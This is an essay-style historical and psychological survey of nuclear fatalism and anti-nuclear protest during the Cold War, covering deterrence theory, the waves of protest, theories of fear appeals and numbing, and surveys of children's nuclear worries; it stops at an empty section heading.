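# Nuclear fatalism, the Doomsday Clock and anti-nuclear mobilization

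## The nuclear threat and the waves of public concern, 1945 to 1991

Nuclear fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will affect whether nuclear war comes. It was common during the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Many people expected a nuclear war and did not expect to survive it, and most of them did nothing about it. Yet three times during the Cold War, large numbers of people joined or backed movements against the weapons, and the last of these movements, in the early 1980s, brought millions into the streets. Atomic scientists tried to keep the danger in view with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. Its hands are set closer to midnight when the *Bulletin*'s editors or advisers judge the world to be in more danger. Psychologists, pollsters and historians have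 all tried to explain why the prospect of nuclear war left some people resigned and moved others to act. Their answers are hard to follow without some history of the weapons and the protests.

### The weapons and the theory behind them

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 used fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms, and can be far more powerful. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within three years. One American test in March 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT and about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

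The public also learned about fallout, the radioactive dust that wind carries away from a nuclear explosion, from the 1954 tests. The historian Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that ash fell over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific. It sickened Japanese fishermen whose boat was eighty-five miles away, and not all of them survived. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it does calcium, was appearing in wheat and milk, and people who had never thought about military strategy had reason to worry about their food.

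The world's nuclear arsenals grew from 236 warheads in 1949 to 33,977 in 1963, according to yearly estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen that appear in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that nuclear states have built some 125,000 warheads, about 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Roughly 12,000 remained at the beginning of 2026, according to the running count in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

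Governments justified these numbers by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The political scientist Bernard Brodie set out the essentials in 1946. In this theory, neither side can stop the other's missiles, but each can hide or protect enough weapons to survive a surprise attack (a "first strike") and destroy the attacker in return (a "second strike"). Striking first would in effect be suicide, so a rational government would never do it. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, publicized the theory widely in 1967 under the name "Assured Destruction". The idea that a large arsenal could make war less likely ran against common sense and comforted many people.

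Critics attacked two weak points in the theory of deterrence. A threat works only if the other side believes it, so a government had to be truly ready to kill an entire society, which many religious thinkers found monstrous. Deterrence also relies on people weighing the consequences of their actions, so it offers much less protection against a faulty radar, a mistaken order or a crisis that leaders can no longer control.

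### Three waves of protest

Public concern about nuclear weapons rose and fell over this period. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote the standard history of the disarmament movement, counts three waves, and in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) he traces each to a different trigger.

The shock of Hiroshima set off a wave of public concern in the late 1940s. Atomic scientists, pacifists, survivors of the bombings and advocates of world government warned that the choice was "One World or None". Their movement faded as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

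Fallout from nuclear tests revived public concern on a much larger scale. After tests in 1954 irradiated the crew of the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, women in Japan began a petition that 32 million people eventually signed, according to *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004). In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew as many as 150,000 people to its marches. American activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, in 1957, and in 1961 some 50,000 women demonstrated in sixty American cities under the name Women Strike for Peace. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to extend the pause in testing that was then in force. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith) calls it the world's closest encounter with a nuclear world war. The second wave of concern subsided after the United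 States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in the summer of 1963, which ended their tests in the atmosphere but still allowed them to test underground.

The third wave began to build some fifteen years later. Its American branch wanted a "nuclear freeze", a halt by both superpowers to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its European branch opposed the "Euromissiles", the intermediate-range missiles that NATO planned to station in Western Europe. An estimated five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983, according to *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013). In late 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which removed such missiles from Europe. The movement then began to decline, and it shrank sharply when the Cold War ended.

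Wittner believes that these movements did much to prevent nuclear war, but his chronology of them does not depend on that claim.

### Boyer's account of the quiet years

Boyer examines the period between the second and third waves of concern and is struck by how abruptly it began. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem. In 1965, 16 percent did. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 2 percent mentioned nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The number of magazine articles, novels and films about nuclear weapons also declined.

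These polls are an imperfect measure of fear because the wording changed between 1959 and 1969, and a question about the most important problem makes people choose among issues. It measures salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds at the time, and a person could have named something else while staying just as frightened of the bomb. Still, the organizations, the magazines and the box office all showed the same trend as the polls.

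Two explanations for the decline in activism already existed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had proposed "psychic numbing", a loss of feeling that shields people from a threat too large to take in. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors for shaping opinion. Boyer partly accepts both, but objects that numbing and military influence were also present when activism was strong, so neither explains why it collapsed in 1963. He offers five reasons of his own.

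People thought the risk had shrunk. The test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the SALT I agreements of 1972, which capped missile launchers and antimissile defenses, looked like steady progress, even though the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the 1963 treaty than in the five years before it. A former government adviser called this sort of diplomacy "cosmetics". Boyer concedes, though, that the lower fear "had a certain rational basis", because fear depends on how likely anyone is to use the weapons as well as on how many there are, and relations had thawed after the Cuban missile crisis.

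The danger also became harder to see. Once the tests went underground, mushroom clouds disappeared from the news, television had little to film, and people talked much less about poisoned milk. The remaining discussion was full of acronyms and missile names like Poseidon and Hound Dog. As coverage declined, the bomb seemed more remote, which gave editors even less reason to cover it.

Nuclear power offered a hopeful picture of the atom to counter the frightening one. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity, medical advances and abundant harvests, and thirty-seven plants were running by 1973. This is probably the weakest of the five explanations. Boyer documents what promoters and magazines told the public far better than what the public felt, and by his own account the power program gathered speed only in the mid-1960s, after public concern had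 already collapsed.

Meanwhile, specialists took over nuclear strategy. Civilian experts at research institutes such as RAND argued in the language of game theory, often from secret data, so ordinary citizens had trouble joining the discussion. They did hear about deterrence, along with the assurance that the arms race would end in a stable stalemate and the warheads would never be launched.

The last factors were the Vietnam War and the student radicals of the New Left. The war seemed more urgent than the bomb because it was already killing people. In July 1966 nuclear disarmament was item nine on the SANE board's agenda, and the other items all concerned Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the leading New Left organization, thought SANE stuffy and autocratic. SDS organizers found that people in poor neighborhoods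 cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. In a 1963 manifesto, SDS also assumed that the managers in Washington were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war without any help from protesters. Boyer finds it odd that the radicals came to share this faith with deterrence theorists.

The dates suggest that the five reasons do not carry equal weight. The Student Peace Union folded almost a year before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, was already describing a changed public mood in January 1964, and he attributed it to the treaty and the easing of tension. So the sense of diminished risk probably started the decline, and Vietnam kept public concern low afterwards. Britain's disarmament movement also faded in the mid-1960s, and a quarrel between SANE and SDS can hardly have caused that.

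### Concern and danger

Set beside the warhead estimates that CNDP India reproduces, Boyer's story looks stranger still.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | World total | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6,444 | 660 | 7,124 | Activists found SANE |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 33,977 | Test ban; second wave ends |
| 1969 | 27,342 | 10,538 | 38,274 | 2 percent of Americans name nuclear war |
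| 1975 | 27,826 | 19,055 | 47,604 | Low, with first signs of revival |
| 1982 | 23,708 | 33,952 | 58,629 | Mass protest |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 70,481 | Protest past its height |

The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew by about 40 percent between 1963 and 1975, while the public paid little attention. All of that net growth was Soviet. The American total fell slightly, although American engineers were learning to put several accurate warheads on one missile, an advance that a warhead count does not capture. Johnston's Archive's *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)* estimates that total explosive power peaked around 1974, when public attention was still low, and had fallen by more than a fifth by 1984, just after the protests peaked.

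Public concern, then, did not rise and fall with the capacity for nuclear destruction. It is harder to tell whether it followed the danger of war, because nobody has a measure of how likely war was in a given year, and Boyer concedes that war may have been less likely in 1970 than in 1962. People seem to have responded to evidence they could see, such as a crisis, a test, a treaty signing or a president's speech.

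### The revival of 1975 to 1978

In *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, Wittner (2003) traces the third wave to 1975, when activists began returning to the issue. Histories often start it later, with NATO's decision of December 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe or with the confrontation of the early 1980s. Wittner attributes the activists' return to the end of the Vietnam War, which freed them to work on other causes; environmentalists' alarm about nuclear power; the United Nations special session on disarmament in 1978, which gave campaigners a date and a focus; and the weakening of détente (the easing of relations between the superpowers).

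This is nearly the reverse of Boyer's list. The Vietnam War had drawn activists away, and its end let them return. Peaceful uses of atomic energy had once reassured people but now frightened them. Détente had made war seem remote, but it was now failing. The two historians studied different years and partly different countries but identified much the same conditions, which makes both accounts more believable, though neither historian can say how much each condition contributed.

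By late 1978, according to Wittner, activists had built much of the structure that the mass movement would later use. The crowds came after 1980, when officials of the new Reagan administration talked loosely about nuclear war. Frightened people could then join existing organizations that held meetings and had specific demands.

### Expectation, worry, fatalism and action

In December 1959 President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach*, a film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. The civil defense director, Leo Hoegh, complained that it left people with "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined preparedness. Analysts at the State Department and the United States Information Agency feared instead that its emotional force would push audiences toward "radical solutions" such as banning nuclear weapons. Boyer found both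 opinions in Eisenhower's papers.

Expecting a nuclear war is different from worrying about it, being fatalistic about it or acting on it, though people often confuse the four. Expectation is a judgment of how likely war is. Worry is how often, or how strongly, the prospect troubles someone. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome, and a fatalist may be gloomy or calm about that. Action is what a person does in response, such as marching, writing to a senator or digging a shelter.

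Expectation of war and anti-nuclear protest often did not rise and fall together. Polls in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* show that Americans' expectation of another world war rose with the onset of the Cold War, the Czech coup of 1948 and the Communist victory in China in 1949, while the first wave of protest was dying out. In 1951, when there was little protest, Gallup found that half of Americans would feel unsafe where they lived in an atomic war. At the end of 1983, expectation and protest were both high. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52 percent of Americans then put the chance of a world war within ten years at even or better, a share that had fallen to 29 percent by 1989. The same study used surveys from 1990 to show that people with more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, which was also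 a response to the threat, though a private one.

Fear of nuclear war also does not determine which side a person will take. Wittner warns that hawks can use it to argue for more weapons, and he advises campaigners to pair any account of the danger with a practical alternative.

Survey questions can blur these distinctions even when researchers try to keep them. For *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl (2020) asked two samples of Americans in 2018 separate questions about risk, apathy and action. Respondents rated their own chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at about 44 out of 100 on average, near Cold War levels. When offered links to more information, fewer than one in four clicked on any. But the apathy scale combined two items about avoiding the subject with a third, that in an attack "there is not much I could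 do to save my own life". An activist could agree with that third item. Many disarmament campaigners worked to prevent nuclear war because they thought it unsurvivable.

It is hard to establish whether worry about nuclear war causes activism. A single survey may find that worried people sign more petitions, but it cannot show whether worry led them to sign, whether joining a group made them worry, or whether their politics produced both. Repeated polls show the order of events, but only for whole populations, not for individuals. A quasi-experiment, such as a comparison of people before and after a television broadcast, narrows the period in which a change occurred to days or weeks. It cannot fully separate the effect of the program from that of the publicity around it, or the effect of watching from existing differences between people who chose to watch and those who didn't.

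Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people to messages at random, so that a difference between large enough groups most likely comes from the message. But they usually don't show how long the effect lasts. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer questions how long this lasted, comparing the students to drivers who slow down after passing a wreck and speed up again a few miles on. Reports from therapeutic workshops describe people going through a stronger experience, but the participants volunteered, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how they would have fared at home. Archives and memoirs are the best source on what governments and movements did and in what order, but the many causes are hard to separate, and officials had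 their own reasons for saying what had influenced them.

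## Why expecting catastrophe might paralyze or motivate: the theories

In 1984 Peter Sandman, a Rutgers University journalism professor who also campaigned against nuclear weapons, was puzzled by polls showing that most Americans thought a nuclear war likely in their lifetime and that most did not expect to survive one. He reckoned that about half the country or more expected to die that way. In an interview for a Rutgers magazine, Sandman and Jones discussed how a rational person with that expectation might drop everything to work on preventing the war, try to escape it (perhaps by moving to New Zealand), or decide that nothing would help and enjoy the time left. Hardly anyone was doing any of these things, and people were still saving for their children's college education.

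Activists, psychiatrists and psychologists had different explanations for why people did not act against the nuclear threat, and these led to conflicting advice. If people did nothing because they had not grasped the danger, campaigners should describe it more vividly. But if people were already more frightened than they could bear, a vivid description might make them shut the danger out. And if they saw no way to help, how frightened they were might not matter much.

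### The "bombing run"

Many campaigners assumed that the public did not yet understand how terrible a nuclear war would be. The best known of them was Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician who in 1978 revived the American group Physicians for Social Responsibility. In one town after another, she described what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded there at that moment. Insiders called the lecture the "bombing run". Sandman and Valenti (1986) wrote in *Scared stiff*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that hundreds of activists were giving their own versions every week.

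One reason for such lectures, according to the psychiatrist Robert Winer, was that most people experience the nuclear threat as remote, impersonal and vague. Sandman and Valenti cite some evidence for this, a 1983 study in which Susan Fiske and two colleagues found that people tended to describe nuclear war in abstractions, and that those with more concrete images were more likely to be activists. But activists attended many lectures and watched many films about nuclear war, so they may have acquired the images after they joined.

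If the campaigners were right, inactive people should understand less well what a nuclear war would be like, and a vivid account should prompt them to act. Thousands of activists did trace their activism to a Caldicott speech, but nobody counted the people who heard one and did nothing.

By 1984 Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought the lecture on nuclear war was no longer useful. Someone had interrupted it to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The following year Sanford Gottlieb, who ran a campus group, warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students "more impotent and depressed" than before. These are anecdotes about people who had already heard a good deal about nuclear war, so the lecture may still have worked on newcomers.

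### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton developed his theory from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima. He believed they had protected themselves from the death around them by ceasing to feel, which he called "psychic closing-off". The critic Alvarez (1970) quotes Lifton's account of the survivor's unspoken reasoning: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place". Closing off also spared survivors a sense of complete helplessness. Lifton thought it was useful in the short run and reversible.

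He then extended the idea, under the name of psychic numbing, to people who had never been near a bomb. In a conversation with Carroll published in 2022, Lifton says that nuclear weapons cause numbing so readily because their destructiveness has no precedent and the mind instinctively avoids it. Authorities often encourage the numbing, but he told an interviewer for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, a profile of his work, that it would have happened without them.

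In this theory, numb people are still aware of the bomb. They lead what Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, calls a "double life", making ordinary plans while also carrying images of extinction. A numb person might tell a pollster that war is likely and that she seldom worries about it. The theory can be tested when something weakens her defenses. If Lifton is right, strong distress should come out, whereas someone who had merely failed to grasp the danger would have no such distress to release. Joanna Macy, who ran workshops for people troubled by the nuclear threat, worked from a similar idea of repressed despair.

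That test is hard to carry out. A person who has suppressed her fear looks the same on a questionnaire as a person who has none. If researchers treat low reported fear as evidence of numbing, almost any answer fits the theory, so they need separate evidence that the fear exists. The theory also has difficulty explaining the timing of protest because, as Boyer objected, people were presumably numb in the years of strong protest too. Lifton would reply that collective protest helps people break out of numbing. That may be true, but it does not explain what starts the protest.

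Lifton told Carroll that people need some nuclear fear, enough to stimulate them but not so much that it overwhelms them, so he did not conclude from his theory that campaigners should stop frightening people. In the 1987 essay he goes further and asks people to confront "nothingness", a world with no human beings left in it, because imagining it may lead them to rebel and work to prevent it. He also thought the numbing had begun to lift. In *Beyond psychic numbing*, in 1982, he found hope in the growing public awareness behind the movement against nuclear arms.

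### Threat, efficacy and how they combine

Psychologists who researched health campaigns studied the problem through "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to change what people think or do. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain when such messages work. In his account, a person weighs the danger's severity, its likelihood, and whether the recommended action would prevent it (response efficacy).

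Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added a fourth judgment, self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out the action. A smoker may be sure that quitting would save her life but also sure that she can't quit. Maddux and Rogers had 153 student smokers read essays that varied all four judgments. Students intended more strongly to quit when the essay made illness seem more likely or quitting seem more effective. Self-efficacy also strengthened their intentions and changed how much those two judgments mattered.

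Rogers at first expected severity, likelihood and response efficacy to multiply together, as the two factors do in expectancy-value theory, an older account of motivation. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains that if either factor in the older theory is zero, motivation is zero. Applied to nuclear war, this would mean that a person who thinks nothing can be done will do nothing, however frightened she is.

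An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. "Threat" combines severity and likelihood, and "efficacy" combines the two kinds of efficacy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna is nearly certain that a terrible war is coming and doubts that anything can stop it, so her threat is 0.9 and her efficacy is 0.1. Ben is at 0.5 on both. The table shows each person's motivation to act before and after a message that raises either threat or efficacy by 0.1.

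| | Anna now | Anna, more threat | Anna, more efficacy | Ben now | Ben, more threat | Ben, more efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum rule | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Under the sum rule, Anna and Ben are equally motivated, and frightening them works as well as encouraging them. Under the product rule, Ben is almost three times as motivated as Anna. Frightening Anna further adds little to her motivation, while encouraging her by the same amount adds nine times as much. More fear never reduces motivation under either rule, though it can fail to increase it.

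Rogers dropped the product rule in a 1983 chapter because experiments had not supported it. Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024) quote his replacement in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*. Severity and likelihood add up within a person's judgment of the threat, and the two kinds of efficacy add up within their judgment of how well they can cope. The revised theory is not the simple sum in the table, because elements of the two judgments can then interact, so the effect of more threat may still depend on efficacy.

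In a later experiment, reported in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) told 89 students about a hypothetical danger and varied how harmful and probable it was and how well the remedy worked. An additive rule fitted the students' intentions well, but a multiplicative one did not. Rogers cautioned that people reason very logically about how they would respond to an imaginary danger, and less so when they face a real one.

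### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model allows for a message so frightening that it backfires, which neither rule in the table does. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) drew on Rogers and on Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people who hear a warning first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message, whatever remedy it offers. This happened in 1988, when American health authorities urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into homes. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people felt at risk, and few responded.

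If the threat seems serious, she then asks whether she can do anything about it. If she believes she can, she tries to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If she believes she can't, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by refusing to think about cancer, deciding that the warning is exaggerated, or feeling manipulated. Witte calls the point at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the "critical point". A person with moderate efficacy responds more and more constructively as a threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and she gives up.

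To predict how an audience will respond, Witte puts its answers about threat and efficacy on a common scale and subtracts threat from efficacy. A positive score means that people are controlling the danger, and a negative one that they are controlling their fear. If the invented numbers above stand in for such scores, Anna is at −0.8, deep in fear control, and Ben is at exactly zero. A frightening lecture that raises perceived threat by 0.1 moves Anna to −0.9 and Ben to −0.1. The lecture would have motivated Ben under both of the earlier rules, but under this one it pushes him into denial. For an audience like Anna, Witte advises leaving the threat alone and talking about what works.

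The model's account of fear control has had less support than the rest. Witte tried the formula on 40 students who had read a message about AIDS. Those with positive scores had better attitudes toward condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them could easily have been chance, and Witte called the results preliminary. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which followed 164 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic, supported all the predictions about danger control but not those about fear control.

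Nuclear weapons also fit the model awkwardly. Witte lists nuclear fallout among the hazards that people find highly threatening and feel unable to do much about, which should produce fear control. But one of her examples of fear control is "angry protests" by people who live next to a nuclear reactor, and a disarmament campaign would count such protests as a success. The model grew out of messages that recommend precautions people can take individually, and in that setting it makes sense to treat lashing out as a distraction from the precaution. When the only remedy is political, protest may be the way to control the danger. Because the model groups protest with denial, it is little help in explaining why some frightened people marched and others avoided the subject.

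### Inaction as a reasonable choice

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, attributed the general lack of action to a sense that what one individual does makes no difference. This explanation does not depend on repressed fear. People could believe that war was likely, know that it would be catastrophic, and still see no point in doing anything.

An evening of campaigning is worth it only if *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *d* is the amount by which the evening lowers the chance of war, *H* is the harm the war would do, and *c* is the burden on the campaigner. If *d* is zero, the product is zero however large *H* is, so a lecture that doubles a listener's estimate of the horror gives them no more reason to campaign. This is the product rule again, but it is much harder to dispute here because it describes what would be worth doing, not how people's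 minds combine information.

Whether inaction is reasonable depends on what *H* includes. Suppose, again with an invented number, that one person's work lowers the chance of war by one in a billion. If she counts only her own life, she should probably stay home. But if the war would kill a billion people and she counts them all equally, her work saves one life on average, which is a lot for an evening's work. Nobody knows the value of *d*, and a fatalist who sets it at exactly zero is making a strong claim with no better evidence than the optimist has.

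The calculation also highlights political efficacy, the belief that one's own or one's group's political action can change what governments do. This is easy to overlook in the health theories, since sunscreen protects the person wearing it without millions of other people having to wear it too. A woman may feel able to sign a petition and believe that an arms agreement would prevent a war, but still think that her signature won't bring the agreement about.

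Fuld and Nevin also claimed that people who see no difference between the results of acting and not acting may stop noticing real threats, which reverses Lifton's usual order of events. Sandman described a similar pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to a study he had read, residents who felt unable to move away because of a mortgage, a job or children in school were more likely to think the plant could safely reopen than those who felt free to leave. In this account, people feel helpless first, and their fear fades because it is no use to them.

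Fuld and Nevin concluded that teaching people about nuclear war will accomplish little unless it also gives them a sense of personal efficacy. Witte would expect frightening a helpless audience to make things worse, while Fuld and Nevin's account implies that it should mostly make no difference. If Fuld and Nevin are right and Lifton is wrong, a credible plan should be enough to get people to act, without their first having to release hidden grief or terror.

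### Anger, love, hope and action

Sandman and Valenti combined several of these ideas into practical advice for activists. They argued that Americans could not be apathetic, because polls showed that they knew the threat was dire. They also ruled out paralysis by terror, because inactive adults acknowledged little nuclear fear, while children and activists reported high levels. They concluded by elimination that these adults must be numb, and "actively working at not caring".

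The polls are evidence, but the conclusion inferred from them holds only if the list of possible explanations is complete, and it omits Fuld and Nevin's. Sandman had come close to that explanation himself two years earlier, when he summed up what people were telling pollsters as "I am powerless, therefore it is stupid to think about it". A person who reasons that way may be avoiding the subject without suppressing any terror. Sandman also said at the time that he had a hunch that activists differed from other people in their sense of efficacy.

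Sandman and Valenti argued that frightening a numb audience would only deepen the numbness, a claim they called "our wager". They acknowledged that most research on fear appeals pointed the other way. A famous 1953 experiment had found that a mild lecture on brushing teeth worked better than an alarming one, but two reviews in the 1980s concluded that stronger appeals generally produce more change. Sandman and Valenti replied that the experiments had tested people who cared little about the danger and had barely scared them. A graphic talk about house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, but it is no use to a person whose house is burning. This is a fair objection to applying the research to nuclear war, but it isn't evidence for their own view, since by their account almost nobody had studied very frightened audiences, let alone numb ones. Their closest evidence was a set of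 studies in which milder appeals worked as well as strong ones on anxious people, and sometimes better.

In place of terror they prescribed anger, love, hope and action, but the evidence for these is uneven. For anger, they relied on Jerome Frank and Earl Nash's study of peace activists in the early 1960s, which found that the activists' most characteristic emotions were fear and anger. That finding is an odd basis for recommending anger and warning against fear. For love, they cited an experiment on support for community fallout shelters, in which threats to a person's family persuaded better than threats to the person alone. But those messages were also fear appeals, so the experiment suggests that campaigners might frighten people about their children.

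The idea that hope motivates action has the best support. One of the two reviews, by Stephen Sutton, found strong evidence that people are more inclined to act on a solution they think is effective, however frightened they are. Surveys of activists supported this. Sandman and Valenti also believed that the nuclear freeze campaign attracted millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope, and lost many of them by 1985 when that hope faded. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

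Sandman and Valenti based their case for action on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people who have done something look for reasons to think it was right. People who circulated petitions had noticed that passersby were more likely to read the leaflet after signing than before. Sandman and Valenti therefore advised organizers to start newcomers on something easy and public that felt effective, and to save most of the information for later. If they were right, a sense of efficacy may be as much a result of activism as a cause of it. They also recognized that a first step has to be small enough for a beginner to succeed at, and that a success that small may look pitiful beside the threat of nuclear war.

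## Surveys of children and adolescents

Lifton thought that people who seemed calm about nuclear war had numbed themselves to it, while Fuld and Nevin thought such people felt powerless. Surveys of schoolchildren bear on both ideas because, in a few of them, researchers asked the same children how much they worried about nuclear war and how much they thought anyone could do about it. But the researchers mostly wanted to know whether the threat troubled children and whether it was harming them.

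### The first questionnaires

In 1962 the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and colleagues in New York asked 311 children aged 10 to 17 to imagine the world ten years later, to describe how they would like it to be different, and to make three wishes. The questions did not mention war. The children wrote about flying cars, trips to the moon and lots of money, but 70 percent also brought up war or peace, as Escalona (1964) reports in *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*. One twelve-year-old predicted a new form of transport and then added, "Maybe we will not even be here 10 years from now."

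Escalona's group used four versions of the questionnaire, all in the New York area, and collected some of the answers before the Cuban missile crisis and some after it. She warned against generalizing from the answers, even to the rest of the city. Another psychologist, Milton Schwebel, ran his own survey in the same period. According to The Harvard Crimson, he found much the same as she did: children were afraid of nuclear war, and many expected the bomb to go off.

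Researchers then largely dropped the subject until the late 1970s, much as the public did. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack took it up again for a task force of the American Psychiatric Association. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave 1,143 students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore questionnaires that asked questions such as "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" Most students were concerned about some aspect of the threat and some were afraid, but very few had taken an active position on it. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, calls these results preliminary. He and Mack had not sampled systematically, and every question was about nuclear matters, so the students knew what interested the researchers.

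### National samples

Much better data came from Monitoring the Future, a survey of American high school seniors that the University of Michigan has run every year since 1975. Jerald Bachman and his colleagues questioned between 16,662 and 18,924 seniors a year, in about 130 schools chosen to represent the country. The survey covered many subjects besides nuclear war. The researchers asked students whether they worried never, seldom, sometimes or often about each of a list of national problems, including the "chance of nuclear war". They also asked whether students agreed that nuclear or biological weapons would probably wipe out "all mankind" in their lifetimes. Beardslee gives the results for the classes of 1976 and 1982.

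| | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Girls' worry rose in a similar way. Frequent worry among boys more than quadrupled, while the expectation of annihilation grew by only about half. In 1976 three times as many boys expected annihilation as worried often about nuclear war, so at least 16 percent of all boys expected the end of mankind and did not often worry about a nuclear war. (A few may have had germ warfare in mind.)

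Other large surveys found that many young people expected a nuclear war. When Gallup polled 514 teenagers in the spring of 1984, 51 percent thought it somewhat likely that someone would start a nuclear war in their lifetime, and another 15 percent thought it very likely. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, found that one in five expected to die in a nuclear blast.

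Yet most young people kept planning for a long life. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, which uses the Michigan data, found that most high school seniors between 1975 and 1984 planned and hoped for marriage, children and material comfort. In Gallup's poll, a quarter of the teenagers said that the possibility of nuclear war had seriously influenced how they thought about or planned for the future.

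### Nuclear war among other worries

In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 California students aged 11 to 19 about 20 possible worries, to see how nuclear war ranked among them. The students worried most about a parent's death, then about bad grades, then about nuclear war. More than half thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war in their lifetimes. About half had never talked to their parents about nuclear war.

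In Finland, Solantaus and colleagues mailed a health questionnaire to a systematic sample of 12- to 18-year-olds and received 6,851 replies, a response rate of 81 percent. They asked for each person's three main hopes and three main fears before asking anything about war. War was by far the most common fear, but only about a third of the respondents named peace as a hope. Solantaus suggested that "peace" might mean little to them beyond the absence of war.

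In *Children in fear of nuclear war*, Sommers, Goldberg and colleagues (1986), a Toronto team, describe a questionnaire whose opening they borrowed from the Finnish survey. Teachers gave it to 1,011 students aged 12 to 18 in April 1984. War was the first worry mentioned by 29 percent of the students, compared with 20 percent for employment. Younger students were more likely to put war first, and older ones jobs. But children's worst fears, it seems, are not always what they think about most often, since 37 percent of the students said they thought about job prospects every day and only 10 percent said the same of the nuclear threat.

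Swedish researchers adapted the Californian questionnaire for 917 adolescents aged 13 to 15, and 42 percent chose nuclear war as their greatest worry. Only 17 percent thought adults were very worried. Three-quarters still believed people could do something to prevent a war.

In 1983, the American psychiatrist Eric Chivian worked with Soviet physicians to survey 293 children at two Soviet youth camps. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* says that the study compared them with 200 American children. Almost 90 percent of the Soviet children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, but 75 percent were optimistic about preventing it, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. These results are limited evidence that fear and hope can go together, because nearly all the Soviet children had taken part in officially organized peace education and may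 have been repeating what their teachers had told them. One of the camps was also for children picked for their achievements or good citizenship.

### Concern and despair

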